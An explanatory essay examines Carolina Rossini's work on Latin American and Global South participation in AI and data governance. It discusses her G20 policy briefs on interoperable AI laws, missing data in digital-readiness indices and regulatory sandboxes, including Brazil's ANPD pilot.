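# Carolina Rossini on Latin American and Global South Voices in AI Governance

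## Rossini's route from data governance to AI, and the forums she addresses

Carolina Rossini is a Brazilian technology lawyer who argues that Latin America and the rest of the Global South should have a larger role in writing the rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and for the data that AI systems depend on. The Global South means the lower- and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Pacific; some of her later papers also use the term "Global Majority". The rules include national laws, technical standards, contracts and international agreements, and much of their wording comes from a few governments and organisations. A country that had no part in the drafting may end up with rules suited to other countries' courts, budgets and companies. Rossini came to this problem through questions about who collects data, who may use it and who decides.

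Rossini earned a law degree from the University of São Paulo in 2000 and a master's in intellectual property law from Boston University in 2008, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Carolina Rossini*. She has worked for the telecoms company Telefónica, for Facebook (now Meta), and for the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, two American groups that campaign on digital rights and technology policy. She spent three years as a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, working for the legal scholar Yochai Benkler. She co-founded two think tanks, the Datasphere Initiative and the Portulans Institute, which she ran for its first two years. She directs the public interest technology programmes at the University of Massachusetts and is a professor of practice in public policy there, according to UMass Amherst (2024).

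### Mapping who governs data

Inside a company, data governance means the rules for collecting, storing, sharing and deleting records. Between countries, it means the laws, standards and agreements that determine, for instance, whether a hospital may send patient files to a server abroad. The Datasphere Initiative, which the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network launched in April 2022 alongside a G7 meeting in Berlin, uses a broader concept. Its *Datasphere Governance Atlas 2022* defines the "datasphere" as the whole system of digital data and its relations to human groups and norms. These norms include treaties, statutes, contracts, licences, terms of service, technical standards and software code. On this view, a social network's terms of service govern data just as a privacy statute does, and a government that legislates only on privacy leaves much of the system untouched.

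The Datasphere Initiative complained that officials handle privacy, trade, cybersecurity and content moderation separately, although a decision on one changes the others. In *How the Datasphere helps us understand our relationship with data*, it proposed a fairly modest remedy, which was to complement existing institutions rather than replace them and to borrow working habits from software development, such as small trials and repeated revision. The datasphere concept takes in every norm but offers no way to choose between two that conflict, such as a Brazilian privacy rule and an American company's contract. It is more useful as a guide to what a map should contain, and the Initiative produced such a map first.

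Rossini and a consultant, Barbara Lach, led the team that wrote the Atlas, and Rossini presented it at the launch, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Datasphere Initiative* (2022). Between August 2021 and March 2022, the team listed 261 organisations that had an online presence and did some work on data governance, then used public information to sort them by type, aim, activity and region. The statistics exclude the 41 intergovernmental bodies and cover the other 220 organisations.

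Of the 220 organisations, 61.4% were non-governmental, 15% were coalitions, 13.2% were research bodies, 5.9% were private organisations and 4.5% were government bodies. Of the total, 137 (62%) had their headquarters in the Global North, and 113 aimed to have a global effect. (The Atlas gives 56.5% for the 113, which fits a base of 200; the share of all 220 is 51%.) Only nine organisations covered Latin America and the Caribbean as a whole. Seven were non-governmental groups and two were coalitions, with no government agencies, universities or companies among them.

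In *Mapping organizations in the data governance ecosystem*, a post she signed, Rossini wrote that the 62% figure "arguably informs us where funding, narrative hegemony and skills may be concentrated". By narrative hegemony she means the power to set the terms in which everyone else discusses a subject. She was right to hedge, because the Atlas is limited in sample size, geography and language, according to its foreword, and a search for organisations with websites will tend to find the well-funded ones. She also compared regions. About 54% of the organisations focused on Europe and Central Asia worked on trust, meaning privacy and cybersecurity, while 70% of those focused on Africa worked on data governance at large and the other 30% on social and economic development. Rossini took this as a sign that the regions have different needs, but the European group has only 15 members and the African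 one about ten, so adding a few organisations could change the comparison.

The later edition, *Datasphere Governance Atlas 2025* (Porciuncula, Tomlinson and Rozo-Paz, 2025), profiled 420 organisations and funders and found that 61% focused on the Global South. This does not establish a reversal, because the 2025 figure records where organisations direct their work, while the 2022 figure records where they have their offices. A foundation in Geneva that pays for projects in Bolivia would count as northern in the first Atlas and southern in the second. The number covering Latin America and the Caribbean rose from nine to 17, but the later sample was larger and, unlike the first, included funders.

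### From data as infrastructure to AI

Three weeks after the launch, on 28 April 2022, Rossini moderated a panel on data policy for the Global South. She opened by saying that developing countries were under pressure to handle large volumes of data and the consequences for governance, according to Digital Watch's *Designing innovative data solutions for the global south* (2022). The speakers she questioned made most of the substantive points. Thelma Quaye of Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development on the continent, said that African debates still centred on personal data and neglected the uses of other kinds, and that data protection duties varied by country and put off investors. Lorrayne Porciuncula, the Datasphere Initiative's executive director, warned that developing countries often receive regulatory models imported without regard to their needs.

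When Rossini asked what would encourage better solutions, the panellists disagreed. Quaye wanted governments to harmonise their regulation. Fabrizio Scrollini, who headed the Latin American open data organisation ILDA, thought data regimes would remain very different, so countries should keep their own laws but agree on technical standards and minimum human rights protections. Rossini returned to the choice between common and compatible rules in her 2024 brief on AI law.

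In *Highlights from the UN General Assembly and the role of better data governance* (September 2022), Rozo-Paz and Rossini described data as core infrastructure for the digital economy. They also argued that because governments use statistics to plan services, people missing from the statistics will continue to miss out on those services. Their main examples were women, minorities and people with disabilities, and they proposed rethinking how governments collect data.

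Rossini developed the infrastructure idea in October 2023, in the Datasphere Initiative's *Why achieving the SDGs requires getting serious about data infrastructure*, an essay summarising research by eight of the Initiative's fellows. The SDGs are the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health, climate and other matters. The essay compares data infrastructure to roads, bridges and utilities, which many sectors rely on at once and which make it easier for an economy to grow when they connect well. A health ministry with good records can find the districts that lack clinics, and a planning office with satellite images can track deforestation or urban growth. Many countries in the Global South cannot do this reliably because they lack technical staff and money and their data is fragmented across different systems. The essay therefore calls for investment in national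 data systems, and it presents AI as one of the things they make possible, for example to predict disease outbreaks.

The comparison works best as a case for public spending, since nobody expects each ministry to build its own roads. It works less well on control, because a health database, unlike a bridge, holds information about the people who use it. Scrollini had already objected on the 2022 panel to another popular comparison, data as "the new oil", arguing that data also involves rights and inclusion. The essay also doesn't estimate what national systems would cost or propose who should pay, which is the hard part for a government short of money and engineers.

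AI became a central topic a month later. Brazil held the rotating presidency of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and on 13 and 14 November 2023 the Brazilian network information centre NIC.br and the Datasphere Initiative ran two online workshops for the bloc's members. Rossini (2023) wrote up the results in *Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence in Mercosur*, with the collaboration of Ana Laura Martínez. In her account, debate in the Global North has two separate strands, one about ethics, transparency and human rights and the other about security, risk and lost jobs. She adds that most of the world has a third concern, whether developing countries will take an active part in AI and receive a fair share of the skills and benefits.

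Rossini's report links that concern to how people in the region go online. Many use mobile phones and the apps of a few large companies, so their data flows steadily from South to North. Companies that sell AI services in Mercosur do not share the data they collect from local citizens, which the report treats as a matter for competition authorities as well as privacy regulators. Mercosur countries looked to the EU's data protection regulation as a model, but each adapted it differently, so they did not achieve legal interoperability, meaning enough compatibility between national laws for data and AI systems to cross borders.

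Another speaker at the workshops, Gloria Guerrero of ILDA, complained of "a lack of Latin American representation" in global forums. Rossini's quoted remark was about the surge of rule-making in 2023 across the G7, China and Brazil, which ranged from firm legislation to voluntary codes. The attendance figures suggest that representation is also a problem within the region. Of the 305 people who registered, 79.6% came from Mercosur countries, and 86% of those were Brazilian. Only 0.8% of the Mercosur group, or about two people, came from Paraguay.

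### What the forums can decide

Guerrero's complaint matters more in some forums than in others, because some produce texts that legislators copy and others produce only discussion. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, produces discussion and cannot adopt binding rules. It is multistakeholder, meaning that companies, civil society, academics and engineers take part alongside governments, and anyone may register. Latin America is well established there. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #16 IGF Lac Space* (2025) reports that speakers at a 2025 session counted the Latin American and Caribbean IGF among the first regional forums of its type.

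Rossini's best-documented appearance at the IGF addressed this weakness. In November 2015, when she was Public Knowledge's vice president for international policy, she co-organised and moderated a workshop on trade agreements, as Public Knowledge reported. Burcu Kilic, a fellow organiser, told the audience that they had been proposing the session since 2011 and that the IGF had accepted it for the first time that year. In the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *How Trade Agreements Shape the Future of Internet Governance* (2015), Kilic calls trade agreements "the way the rules are made, not discussed". Governments negotiate them largely behind closed doors and can be bound by them on data flows and copyright, while the IGF is open but has no power to bind anyone.

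There are few other records of what Rossini said in these settings. She moderated a main session at the same IGF and returned in later years for sessions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new technology. In July 2015 she sat on a Brookings Institution panel in Washington about Brazil, the United States and internet governance, *Converging on the Future of Global Internet Governance* (2015). There is no comparable transcript of a talk by her at an OECD event.

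The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, has more influence on the text of laws. Its formal decisions bind members, while its recommendations, including the 2019 AI principles, are non-binding but carry a political commitment from the governments that adhere to them. Member governments vote, and business, trade unions, civil society and engineers advise. The Latin American members are Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. The OECD opened membership talks with Argentina, Brazil and Peru in January 2022. All three had adhered to the AI principles in 2019, so a country can take on the commitments well before it has a vote.

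In July 2023 Peru enacted an AI law, Law 31814, which defines an AI-based system as one that can, for a set of human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The wording is almost identical to the OECD's 2019 definition. Four months later the OECD dropped the condition that humans define the objectives, which left Peru's law with the old wording. Peru was not obliged to borrow the definition, and sharing one makes it easier for laws to fit together, but Peru had no vote on the original or the revision.

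The G20 brings together 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Its Latin American members are Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, so countries such as Paraguay and Bolivia belong to neither the G20 nor the OECD. G20 leaders issue declarations by consensus that have political force but are not legally binding. The country holding the yearly presidency sets much of the agenda. At the Mercosur workshops, the Brazilian law professor Bruno Bioni saw this as an opportunity because Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa were to hold the presidency in succession from 2022 to 2025.

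Think20, or T20, is the network of think tanks and academics that sends proposals to the G20. Its authors have no vote and take no part in the negotiations, and governments need not reply to them. Rossini told UMass Amherst that T20 policy briefs are "crucial for the G20 process" because they bring research and concrete recommendations to governments, though she did not point to a G20 decision that a brief had changed. For a researcher from a country outside the G20, a brief is one of the few ways to put draft wording in front of G20 officials. Rossini and her co-authors submitted three in 2024, when Brazil chaired the G20.

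## 2024: compatible AI laws without a single imported model

Rossini wrote the brief on AI law with J. Carlos Lara, a Chilean lawyer at the digital rights group Derechos Digitales. In *Enhancing Legal and Jurisdictional Interoperability for Artificial Intelligence* (Lara and Rossini, 2024), they asked the G20 to bring national AI laws closer together, but warned that common rules could favour large companies and weaken national protections.

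### Systems that connect and laws that fit together

"Interoperability" began as an engineering term. Technical interoperability means that AI systems can exchange data and use one another's functions, as when a clinic's diagnostic program can read scans from another company's software. Legal interoperability, which the Mercosur countries had not achieved, means that different countries' laws are compatible. A country can have one without the other. For example, two hospitals may use the same file format while the law forbids them to exchange the files.

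Lara and Rossini define the legal kind as "the harmonization of legal frameworks and jurisdictional governance mechanisms". The definition is awkward because harmonisation normally means rewriting laws until they match, and they go on to list the dangers of doing that. Their recommendations include an option that leaves national laws different, so the looser sense of compatibility suits their argument better than their definition.

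They see four obstacles. The main one is that AI laws differ widely, so a company working in several countries faces conflicting requirements and repeated paperwork. Many governments also lack money, and many have a capacity gap, meaning a shortage of the staff, skills, data or infrastructure needed to make and enforce their own rules. The fourth obstacle is sovereignty, since a shared rule limits what a national parliament can decide later. The brief does not estimate what the differences between laws cost, so it is hard to know how much trade or research they prevent.

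Modest precedents already existed. In October 2023 the United States and Singapore compared the American AI Risk Management Framework with Singapore's AI Verify, item by item, to show users what the two had in common. Lara and Rossini also cite research by Luca Belli and Danilo Doneda, who found that data protection laws in the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) were becoming more compatible. The American and Singaporean frameworks are voluntary, however, and governments will find it harder to match binding laws that carry penalties.

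The brief makes six recommendations to the G20:

1. Lead work on a global framework that covers data as well as algorithms. A task force of governments, companies, civil society, academics and engineers would spend several years on a roadmap.
2. Support adaptive regulation, which officials can test and adjust quickly as new risks appear.
3. Develop common standards on data protection, privacy, liability, transparency and accountability, help members to adopt them, and support mutual recognition agreements.
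4. Hold businesses to international human rights law, while respecting each country's democratic decisions.
5. Offer training and technical assistance to developing countries, support regulatory sandboxes and other trials, and encourage exchange between countries of the South.
6. Bring indigenous peoples, women, young people and other under-represented groups into policymaking, and support regional initiatives.

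Lara and Rossini acknowledge a tension between the third and fourth recommendations. They write that civil society groups object to existing rules because the rules do not protect human rights effectively, not because they lack harmony. Common standards could help multinationals, discourage laws written for local conditions and end up weak. "Regulatory diversity is not inherently harmful", they write, so governments have to weigh the purposes of harmonising before they do it.

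They try to resolve the tension by basing the common standards on international human rights law. This law is attractive because it belongs to no single country or bloc and most governments have already accepted much of it. But it is very general. A right to equal treatment does not specify how large a gap between men's and women's hiring rates software may produce, who must measure the gap or how often. Somebody has to write those details, and a government short of specialists will be tempted to copy another country's.

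### An invented example: a Chilean hiring system in Brazil

Suppose a ten-person company in Santiago sells software that ranks job applicants, a supermarket chain in Recife wants to buy it, and both countries have AI laws in force. In this example, Chile's law requires an independent test for bias by sex and age. Brazil's law also requires a test for racial bias and gives rejected applicants the right to have a person review the decision.

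If the laws stay separate, the company must commission a second test, set up a review process and answer to two regulators. A large multinational could afford this, but a firm of ten people might stay out of Brazil. The applicant in Recife keeps every protection that the Brazilian Congress chose.

One harmonised law would let the company test once and sell in both countries. If the two governments settled on the Chilean text, the applicant in Brazil would lose the test for racial bias and the human review, while the Brazilian text would extend both to applicants in Chile. In either case, if one parliament later changed its law alone, the two laws would no longer match.

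Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries keep their own rules but accept each other's as equivalent or compatible. Brazil would keep its law and admit the software on the strength of the Chilean test. The company would save the same money, but the supermarket in Recife would be using a product that nobody has tested for racial bias, although Brazilian law requires such a test for products made at home. Mutual recognition can therefore lower protection in practice while the text of the law stays the same. Brazil could limit the damage by recognising only the parts that match, accepting the Chilean results on sex and age but still requiring the racial test and the human review. The company would save less, but Brazil would keep control of the decision.

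Lara and Rossini mention mutual recognition in a single sentence and do not discuss who would judge that two laws are equivalent, what would happen when one country amended its law, or which regulator would hear a complaint. These questions are hardest for the countries the brief is most concerned about. A regulator needs skilled staff to assess a foreign law and a good reputation before others will accept its certificates. A country without either could end up admitting foreign products while its own companies still faced a second test abroad. The training in the fifth recommendation would have to come before the agreements, or at least alongside them.

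Another difficulty is that the brief proposes these agreements "between members" of the G20, and Chile is not a member. The company in Santiago would benefit only if Brazil signed a separate deal with Chile. Even within the G20, the 19 member countries would need 171 agreements to cover every pair. A single agreement among all of them would be simpler, but only if they first accepted a common minimum.

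### How European the region's bills are

In their brief, Lara and Rossini object to common rules that ignore the countries that will have to apply them, and ask that those countries help write them. They draw on work by the UN, UNESCO and the OECD, and on the Santiago Declaration of 2023, a Latin American statement on ethical AI. They do not single out a foreign law to reject, and they do not mention the European Union's AI Act. Their recommendation to spread "best practices" could still allow extensive copying of foreign rules if those practices come mainly from the European Union or the United States.

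The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules to places where EU law does not apply, because companies follow them worldwide or legislators copy them. Levy Daniel (2025) argues in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* that most of the region's AI bills show the influence of the EU's AI Act. Her main evidence is that they sort AI systems by risk and attach duties to each level, as the EU does. She found this approach in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay. But she thought it might be too early to speak of a Brussels effect, because only Peru had passed a law and most of the other bills would probably fail.

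Pomares, in *AI Governance in Latin America*, reviewed eight countries and reached a similar but slightly softer conclusion. She describes the Chilean government's bill of May 2024 as inspired by the EU's risk-based approach and says that Brazil's bill also follows the AI Act but adapts it to local needs. She gives two reasons why copying the European law would not work well in the region. Latin American countries mostly adopt AI and build applications with it, so rules for developers of the largest general models matter less there. The region also has nothing comparable to the EU's dense network of institutions for carrying out the law.

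Neither author compares the bills with the AI Act clause by clause. A risk-based approach is weak evidence of copying, because digital economy ministers from the United States, China and India, among others, also committed themselves to "risk-based" AI policy in the G20 (2024) declaration from Maceió. The evidence supports European influence on the structure of many bills, but it does not show that legislators have imported the European system of enforcement. Levy Daniel found that most bills were too vague to act on. One Costa Rican bill, which ChatGPT wrote in full, calls for periodic audits of algorithms but includes no steps for carrying them out.

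The strongest case for a separate path comes from Bruno Bioni, who coordinated the T20 task force on digital policy, Laura Schertel Mendes, who was rapporteur of the Senate's commission of jurists on AI, and Virgilio Almeida, a former national secretary for information technology policy. In *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* (2025), they argue that the AI Act is too prescriptive, at more than 200 pages, and will date quickly. They also object to its reliance on central supervisors. They defend the bill that the Brazilian Senate passed in December 2024, which gives most of the work to existing sector regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority. Duties under the bill would range from light for an irrigation system to heavy for a system that decides who receives social assistance.

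Their article uses Texas as shorthand for deregulating to attract Silicon Valley companies, but its criticism is aimed at a law in the Brazilian state of Goiás. They say the law puts the rights of AI developers first and tries to attract data centres without clearly reserving computing capacity for Brazilian industry or universities. If the whole country adopted it, they argue, Brazil would export data and natural resources and import systems that fit it badly.

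Pomares says the Brazilian bill follows the AI Act, while Bioni and his co-authors say it is in no way a copy. They disagree largely about which features to count. Under both laws, duties grow with risk, but the laws differ in who enforces them and how much detail they fix in advance. This is fairly encouraging for Lara and Rossini's purposes, because laws with a similar structure and different institutions are good candidates for mutual recognition. It also means that some of the compatibility they want may come from the EU rather than from a process in which Latin America had a say.

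Levy Daniel reports that the digital rights group Access Now considers the EU's approach incompatible with human rights protection, because it permits some risky uses once a company has met certain conditions. If so, countries that aligned their laws with the European categories would share a weaker standard than the rights-based one in the brief.

### Whether compatibility is itself an import

IT for Change, an Indian digital rights and development organisation, raises a more basic objection, though it is about data governance and not a reply to Lara and Rossini. In *Submission to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance*, its executive director, Gurumurthy (2025), starts from the same distinction as the brief. She argues that fair competition needs common file formats, but that without strong rules on data use, these formats can put privacy at risk and reinforce monopolies. Those rules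 involve political choices about privacy, industry, security and public services. For instance, a UN survey found that G20 countries define sensitive data very differently, which she attributes to different beliefs about privacy and the public interest.

When governments treat such choices as a compatibility problem, she says, standards may fall to the lowest level everybody can accept, or powerful countries may impose "a dominant regulatory grammar" on the rest. In the second case, a developing country can still legislate, but only within categories it did not choose. She also argues that free movement of data benefits countries with the companies and engineers to use it. The others supply raw data and buy back finished services, and trade agreements that guarantee data flows make it harder for them to change course.

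The brief contains a partial answer. Lara and Rossini anticipated the danger of weak standards, insisted that countries decide democratically for themselves, and proposed human rights as a basis, which could serve as a minimum that countries may exceed. Mutual recognition would also let a country keep its own categories. But the minimum protects national choice only if a government can refuse products that fail its own higher standard, and the brief does not establish such a right. Its answer to the economic argument is even weaker, because a country could have excellent privacy law that is compatible with its neighbours' and still earn almost nothing from its data.

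Gurumurthy supports a UN proposal for shared standards on the origin and use of AI training data, and wants binding international principles that leave each country room to control its data flows. She wants the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to do this work, whereas Lara and Rossini addressed the G20, so much of the practical difference between them is the choice of forum. A UN process is also open to Paraguay and Bolivia, but it would probably take longer because far more governments would be involved.

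The Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC has since taken a position close to the brief's. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, written for TEDIC, Sequera Buzarquis argues that countries should not have to adapt to imported models such as the AI Act. She still wants shared rules for reporting AI incidents across borders and common safety thresholds, provided that compatibility does not weaken safeguards. Her list is more specific than Lara and Rossini's. Agreement might start with incident reporting, since two countries can report the same kinds of accident to each other even if they disagree about how to regulate hiring software.

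### Participation at the Paris and India summits

The brief's sixth recommendation is inclusive policymaking with "meaningful participation". The international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 are a useful test of such participation, although they are separate from the G20. France hosted one in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the next in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South.

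An estimated 50,000 people came to the main venue of the AI summit in New Delhi, and 88 countries and international organisations signed the final text, according to Davison (2026), in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*. Southern governments influenced the agenda. The text stressed fairer access to AI resources, and speakers spent much of their time on local languages, farming, health and education. Rachel Adams, head of the Global Centre on AI Governance, saw in this a "third way" between American innovation policy and European regulation.

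Their citizens had much less influence on the text. Sequera Buzarquis reports that the organisers of both summits kept civil society groups away from the negotiating tables, and she calls the groups' participation largely symbolic, especially for those from the South. TEDIC was one of the groups seeking a place, so this is an interested party's account, but Adams also called the lack of civil society engagement a "democratic deficiency". Delegates told Davison that some of the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels.

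Wider participation would not have been enough to produce common rules. The declarations from Paris and New Delhi do not bind governments, and neither summit produced an agreement on how to regulate AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi. Lara and Rossini expected consensus to be difficult because countries have competing interests and values, but they did not plan for a leading AI power that rejects global governance altogether. In that case, a smaller agreement among willing countries, perhaps within Latin America, looks more realistic than a global framework.

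### What the G20 did with the proposals

The brief had to pass through several stages of selection before it could reach a minister. T20 Brasil, the network's organisation under the Brazilian presidency, condensed more than 300 briefs into one communiqué in 2024. Its digital chapter called for a global framework on AI accountability, a new data group called Data20 and "regulatory parity based on human rights and data justice". These proposals are close to Lara and Rossini's aims, but the chapter did not include mutual recognition.

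On 10 September 2024 the G20's official groups for civil society (C20), trade unions (L20), think tanks (T20) and women (W20) published a joint statement, the *São Luís Declaration* (2024). Like the brief, it asked for "regulatory interoperability" while accepting that countries' approaches may vary. The groups also wanted a scientific panel on AI, based in a Global South country and similar to the UN's climate panel. They planned to deliver the statement to the G20's digital working group at its final meeting in Maceió, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

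The ministers adopted their own declaration there on 13 September, three days after the statement appeared, which left little time to change a text that so many governments had to approve. The ministers "take note" of contributions from T20 and the other groups and describe them as inputs to future work. An annex to the declaration recommends that countries exchange views on policy "with a view to fostering interoperable frameworks". This recommendation is the closest the ministers came to the brief's main proposal, and it commits nobody to common standards or mutual recognition. Lara and Rossini themselves point out that the UN's advisory body on AI had already called for governance that works across jurisdictions in December 2023, so the recommendation is not good evidence that their brief had an effect.

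South Africa took over the G20 presidency for 2025 and ran a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. The brief had also recommended a task force, but one that would produce a roadmap to compatible laws. The AI section of the G20 leaders' declaration, issued in Johannesburg in November 2025, contains no such roadmap and no mention of mutual recognition. Leaders recognised "the need to incorporate the voices of developed and developing countries" and welcomed a voluntary AI for Africa Initiative, meant to widen access to computing power, training and data. Of the brief's six recommendations, the one on capacity most clearly matches what the G20 went on to do, although the initiative is for Africa and not Latin America.

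The United States, which boycotted the Johannesburg summit, holds the G20 presidency for 2026 and has narrowed the agenda to deregulation, energy, technology and trade. Ministers agreed on principles for emerging technologies and initiatives on AI adoption and workforce development, the Lowy Institute reports in *The G20 under Trump*. Washington also shut South Africa out of the year's meetings, breaking the arrangement in which the past, present and next hosts work together. The multi-year task force that Lara and Rossini proposed would depend on that continuity. It would also depend on the UN bodies whose work they cite, but the hosts did not invite the heads of the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to the leaders' summit, according to Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*.

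## 2024 and 2025: missing data, scarce expertise and regulatory sandboxes

Compatible laws do little to help a government that cannot measure its own digital economy or has no officials who understand AI. Rossini's other two G20 briefs of 2024 deal with these capacity gaps. One, written with Rafael Escalona Reynoso and Mariam Chaduneli, is about countries that lack the data to appear in international rankings. The other, written with Giovana Carneiro and Thiago Moraes, is about regulatory sandboxes.

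### Countries missing from the index

The Network Readiness Index combines many measures into a single score and ranks countries by how ready they are to use digital technology. The Portulans Institute, which Rossini co-founded, publishes it with Oxford University's Saïd Business School. In their brief for T20 Brasil, Rossini, Escalona Reynoso and Chaduneli report that the 2023 edition left out at least 60 of 195 countries for lack of data. Most were developing economies, and Rossini and her co-authors single out Congo, Sudan, Sierra Leone, Gabon, Turkmenistan and Belize for their difficulties with data.

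If a country counts its broadband subscriptions but has never surveyed its schools' internet access or its adults' digital skills, a score based on subscriptions alone would be misleading. The publishers would have to leave the country out, even if its subscription figure was good.

The authors argue that governments use such indices as roadmaps. A ministry can compare its country with similar ones, track its progress and see where scarce money would do most good. Countries outside the index lose this help, although they often need it most. The authors add that inclusion raises a country's profile with foreign investors and signals a stable, transparent market, but they offer little evidence for this. The work they cite is a guide to environmental, social and governance ratings. Investors also have reasons to avoid Sudan that are unrelated to statistics, and entering the index near the bottom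 might even put them off a country.

The brief lists six causes of missing data. Some countries lack reliable electricity or internet connections, trained analysts, up-to-date tools or money. Sometimes the figures exist, but the office that collects them has poor contact with the organisation that publishes the index. Reporting duties also vary, so a country's figures may not meet the index's requirements. The last two problems are probably the cheapest to fix, because they require communication and agreement rather than new infrastructure.

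The authors propose nine remedies to the G20. The main one is a standard roadmap for collecting and analysing data, with common objectives, methods and minimum tools. They also want methods adapted to individual countries, training in statistics, faster reporting, and agreements that give governments access to data that companies and other organisations hold. They recommend using AI and cloud computing to speed up the work. None of the nine remedies would bring electricity or internet connections to places without them, although the authors list that problem first among the causes and cloud computing depends on both.

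They acknowledge the trade-offs. A standard method makes countries comparable but can miss what matters locally. For instance, a survey about formal employment would give a government little information about a town where most people trade informally. If each country designs its own questions, the answers may be more useful locally but unsuitable for ranking countries. Faster data can also be less complete. Mobile phone records could show this month's internet use but would miss people without phones. A household survey would reach them but take much longer. The authors want audits to catch errors in rushed data, and they warn that advanced tools may widen the gap between countries if local skills do not improve as well.

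The brief does not say which of its nine remedies should come first or who should pay for them, even though it cites an estimate that collecting the indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals alone costs billions of dollars. There is also a question about who defines readiness. Rossini had written in 2022 that northern organisations might hold the power to set the terms of debate, and a country that reorganises its statistics to enter an index accepts the publishers' idea of what is worth measuring. The brief partly answers this objection by asking the G20 to base international practice on indicators that countries develop themselves. Rossini's link to the Portulans Institute gives her an interest in wider coverage of this index, though that does not make the diagnosis wrong.

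### Two kinds of sandbox

Carneiro, Moraes and Rossini propose sandboxes in their brief for T20 Brasil as a way to teach regulators how to examine systems such as medical chatbots, a skill they would not gain from better statistics. The term comes from programming, where a sandbox is a closed environment in which developers can run new code without endangering the rest of a system.

An operational sandbox, which is still close to that meaning, is a secure place to build and test technology, often with data from several organisations. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited process in which a regulator and a developer, sometimes with people the technology affects, test a product against the rules. Three hospitals that pool their scans on a protected server to train a diagnostic program have an operational sandbox. If they then work with the data protection authority to find out whether the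 law allows this use of patients' scans, they are in a regulatory sandbox.

Financial regulators piloted regulatory sandboxes in the mid-2010s. They temporarily suspended some rules so that new companies could enter the market and officials could learn how the new services worked. Data protection authorities had less to suspend, because companies do not need a licence from them to operate. Their sandboxes focus on advice and aim to have developers build privacy into a product from the start, an approach known as privacy by design. In Singapore's sandbox, for example, officials offer guidance through discussion, and participants should not expect exemptions or a final ruling, according to Digital Watch's *Sandboxes for Data Governance* (2023), the record of an IGF session.

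### From application to report: the Brazilian pilot

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, runs a regulatory sandbox that began with a public consultation on 2 October 2023. The sandbox's design drew on methods from CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, according to the ANPD's *Call for Contributions* (2023).

On 27 June 2025, the ANPD invited applications from public and private bodies developing AI systems that process personal data, offering up to three of them 20 months of supervised testing (Digital Policy Alert, *National Data Protection Authority launched regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*). In October the authority chose Metatext, Synapse and IA Greenworld, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*. Its 2026 reports list Prevvine Tecnologia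 as the third participant. During a training phase, each company wrote a "sandbox plan" defining what it would test, and the plan needed approval before testing began.

Testing runs in six cycles. In the three phases of a full cycle, the company fills in technical sheets about its system and how mature it is, specialists test the software, and the company receives a written opinion that guides the next cycle. A centre at the University of São Paulo does most of the technical work. The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 and covered only preparation, according to ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento*. That was nearly two and a half years after the consultation.

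Even with only three companies, the trials required a lot of work before any real test. Prevvine makes a medical chatbot for Brazilian users. The university team planned to have five health professionals from different parts of the country write 30 prompts each and judge the answers. Connecting the chatbot to the university's evaluation platform took three rounds of adjustments. Synapse, whose system manages the flow of rail passengers, needed a private network connection, a dedicated computer at the university and agreed hours for sending data. Metatext, which sells security software for AI systems, had to reduce the scope of its trial before it could start.

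In the second cycle, reviewers gave scores out of 100 using a framework based on UNESCO's recommendations, with 20 points for human dignity and fundamental rights and fewer for areas such as bias, transparency and technical security. Prevvine had given itself 89 points, but the university's reviewers gave it 60, according to *Brazil's ANPD keeps Synapse in AI sandbox despite scoring 45 of 100* (Rijo, 2026). They also found that data the company called anonymous was only pseudonymous, meaning someone could still use extra information to link it to individuals. Brazil's data protection law therefore still applied in full.

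These findings are a good argument for outside review, since a regulator that relied on the company's own answers would have had a much more favorable impression. Synapse scored 45, five points below the stated minimum for continuing, but the ANPD let it stay on conditions. Expelling the company might have defeated the purpose of a sandbox, which is to improve unfinished products. But if the authority can waive the minimum, other applicants and the public need to know when it will do so.

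The last step is a public report on what the regulator and the companies learned. Carneiro, Moraes and Rossini point to the British and Norwegian data protection authorities, which publish such reports regularly. The Norwegian authority also uses podcasts and webinars. Reports must leave out trade secrets, or companies will not apply, but the authors think experience in both countries shows that regulators can do this. The ANPD has gone further in one respect by reporting after each of the first two cycles instead of waiting for the end.

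### Three recommendations and a European model

Carneiro, Moraes and Rossini first recommend that AI sandboxes not focus on relaxing rules. They write that some flexibility helps people experiment, but that regulators need to supervise the trial and protect human rights throughout. Their main example is the EU's AI Act. They say early drafts leaned towards innovation, while the version the European Parliament approved added safeguards, including powers for authorities to supervise and correct what happens in a sandbox.

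Article 57 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, treats compensation and fines differently. If a chatbot in a sandbox tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the patient can still seek compensation from the developer under existing liability rules. But the authorities may not impose an administrative fine for breaches of the AI Act if the developer has kept to the terms of the trial. Without that protection, a company that showed a regulator its mistakes could be giving it evidence for a fine. The authors add that no country is likely to suspend its criminal law for a trial, and that a regulator may decide that some rights are too important to waive even for a trial.

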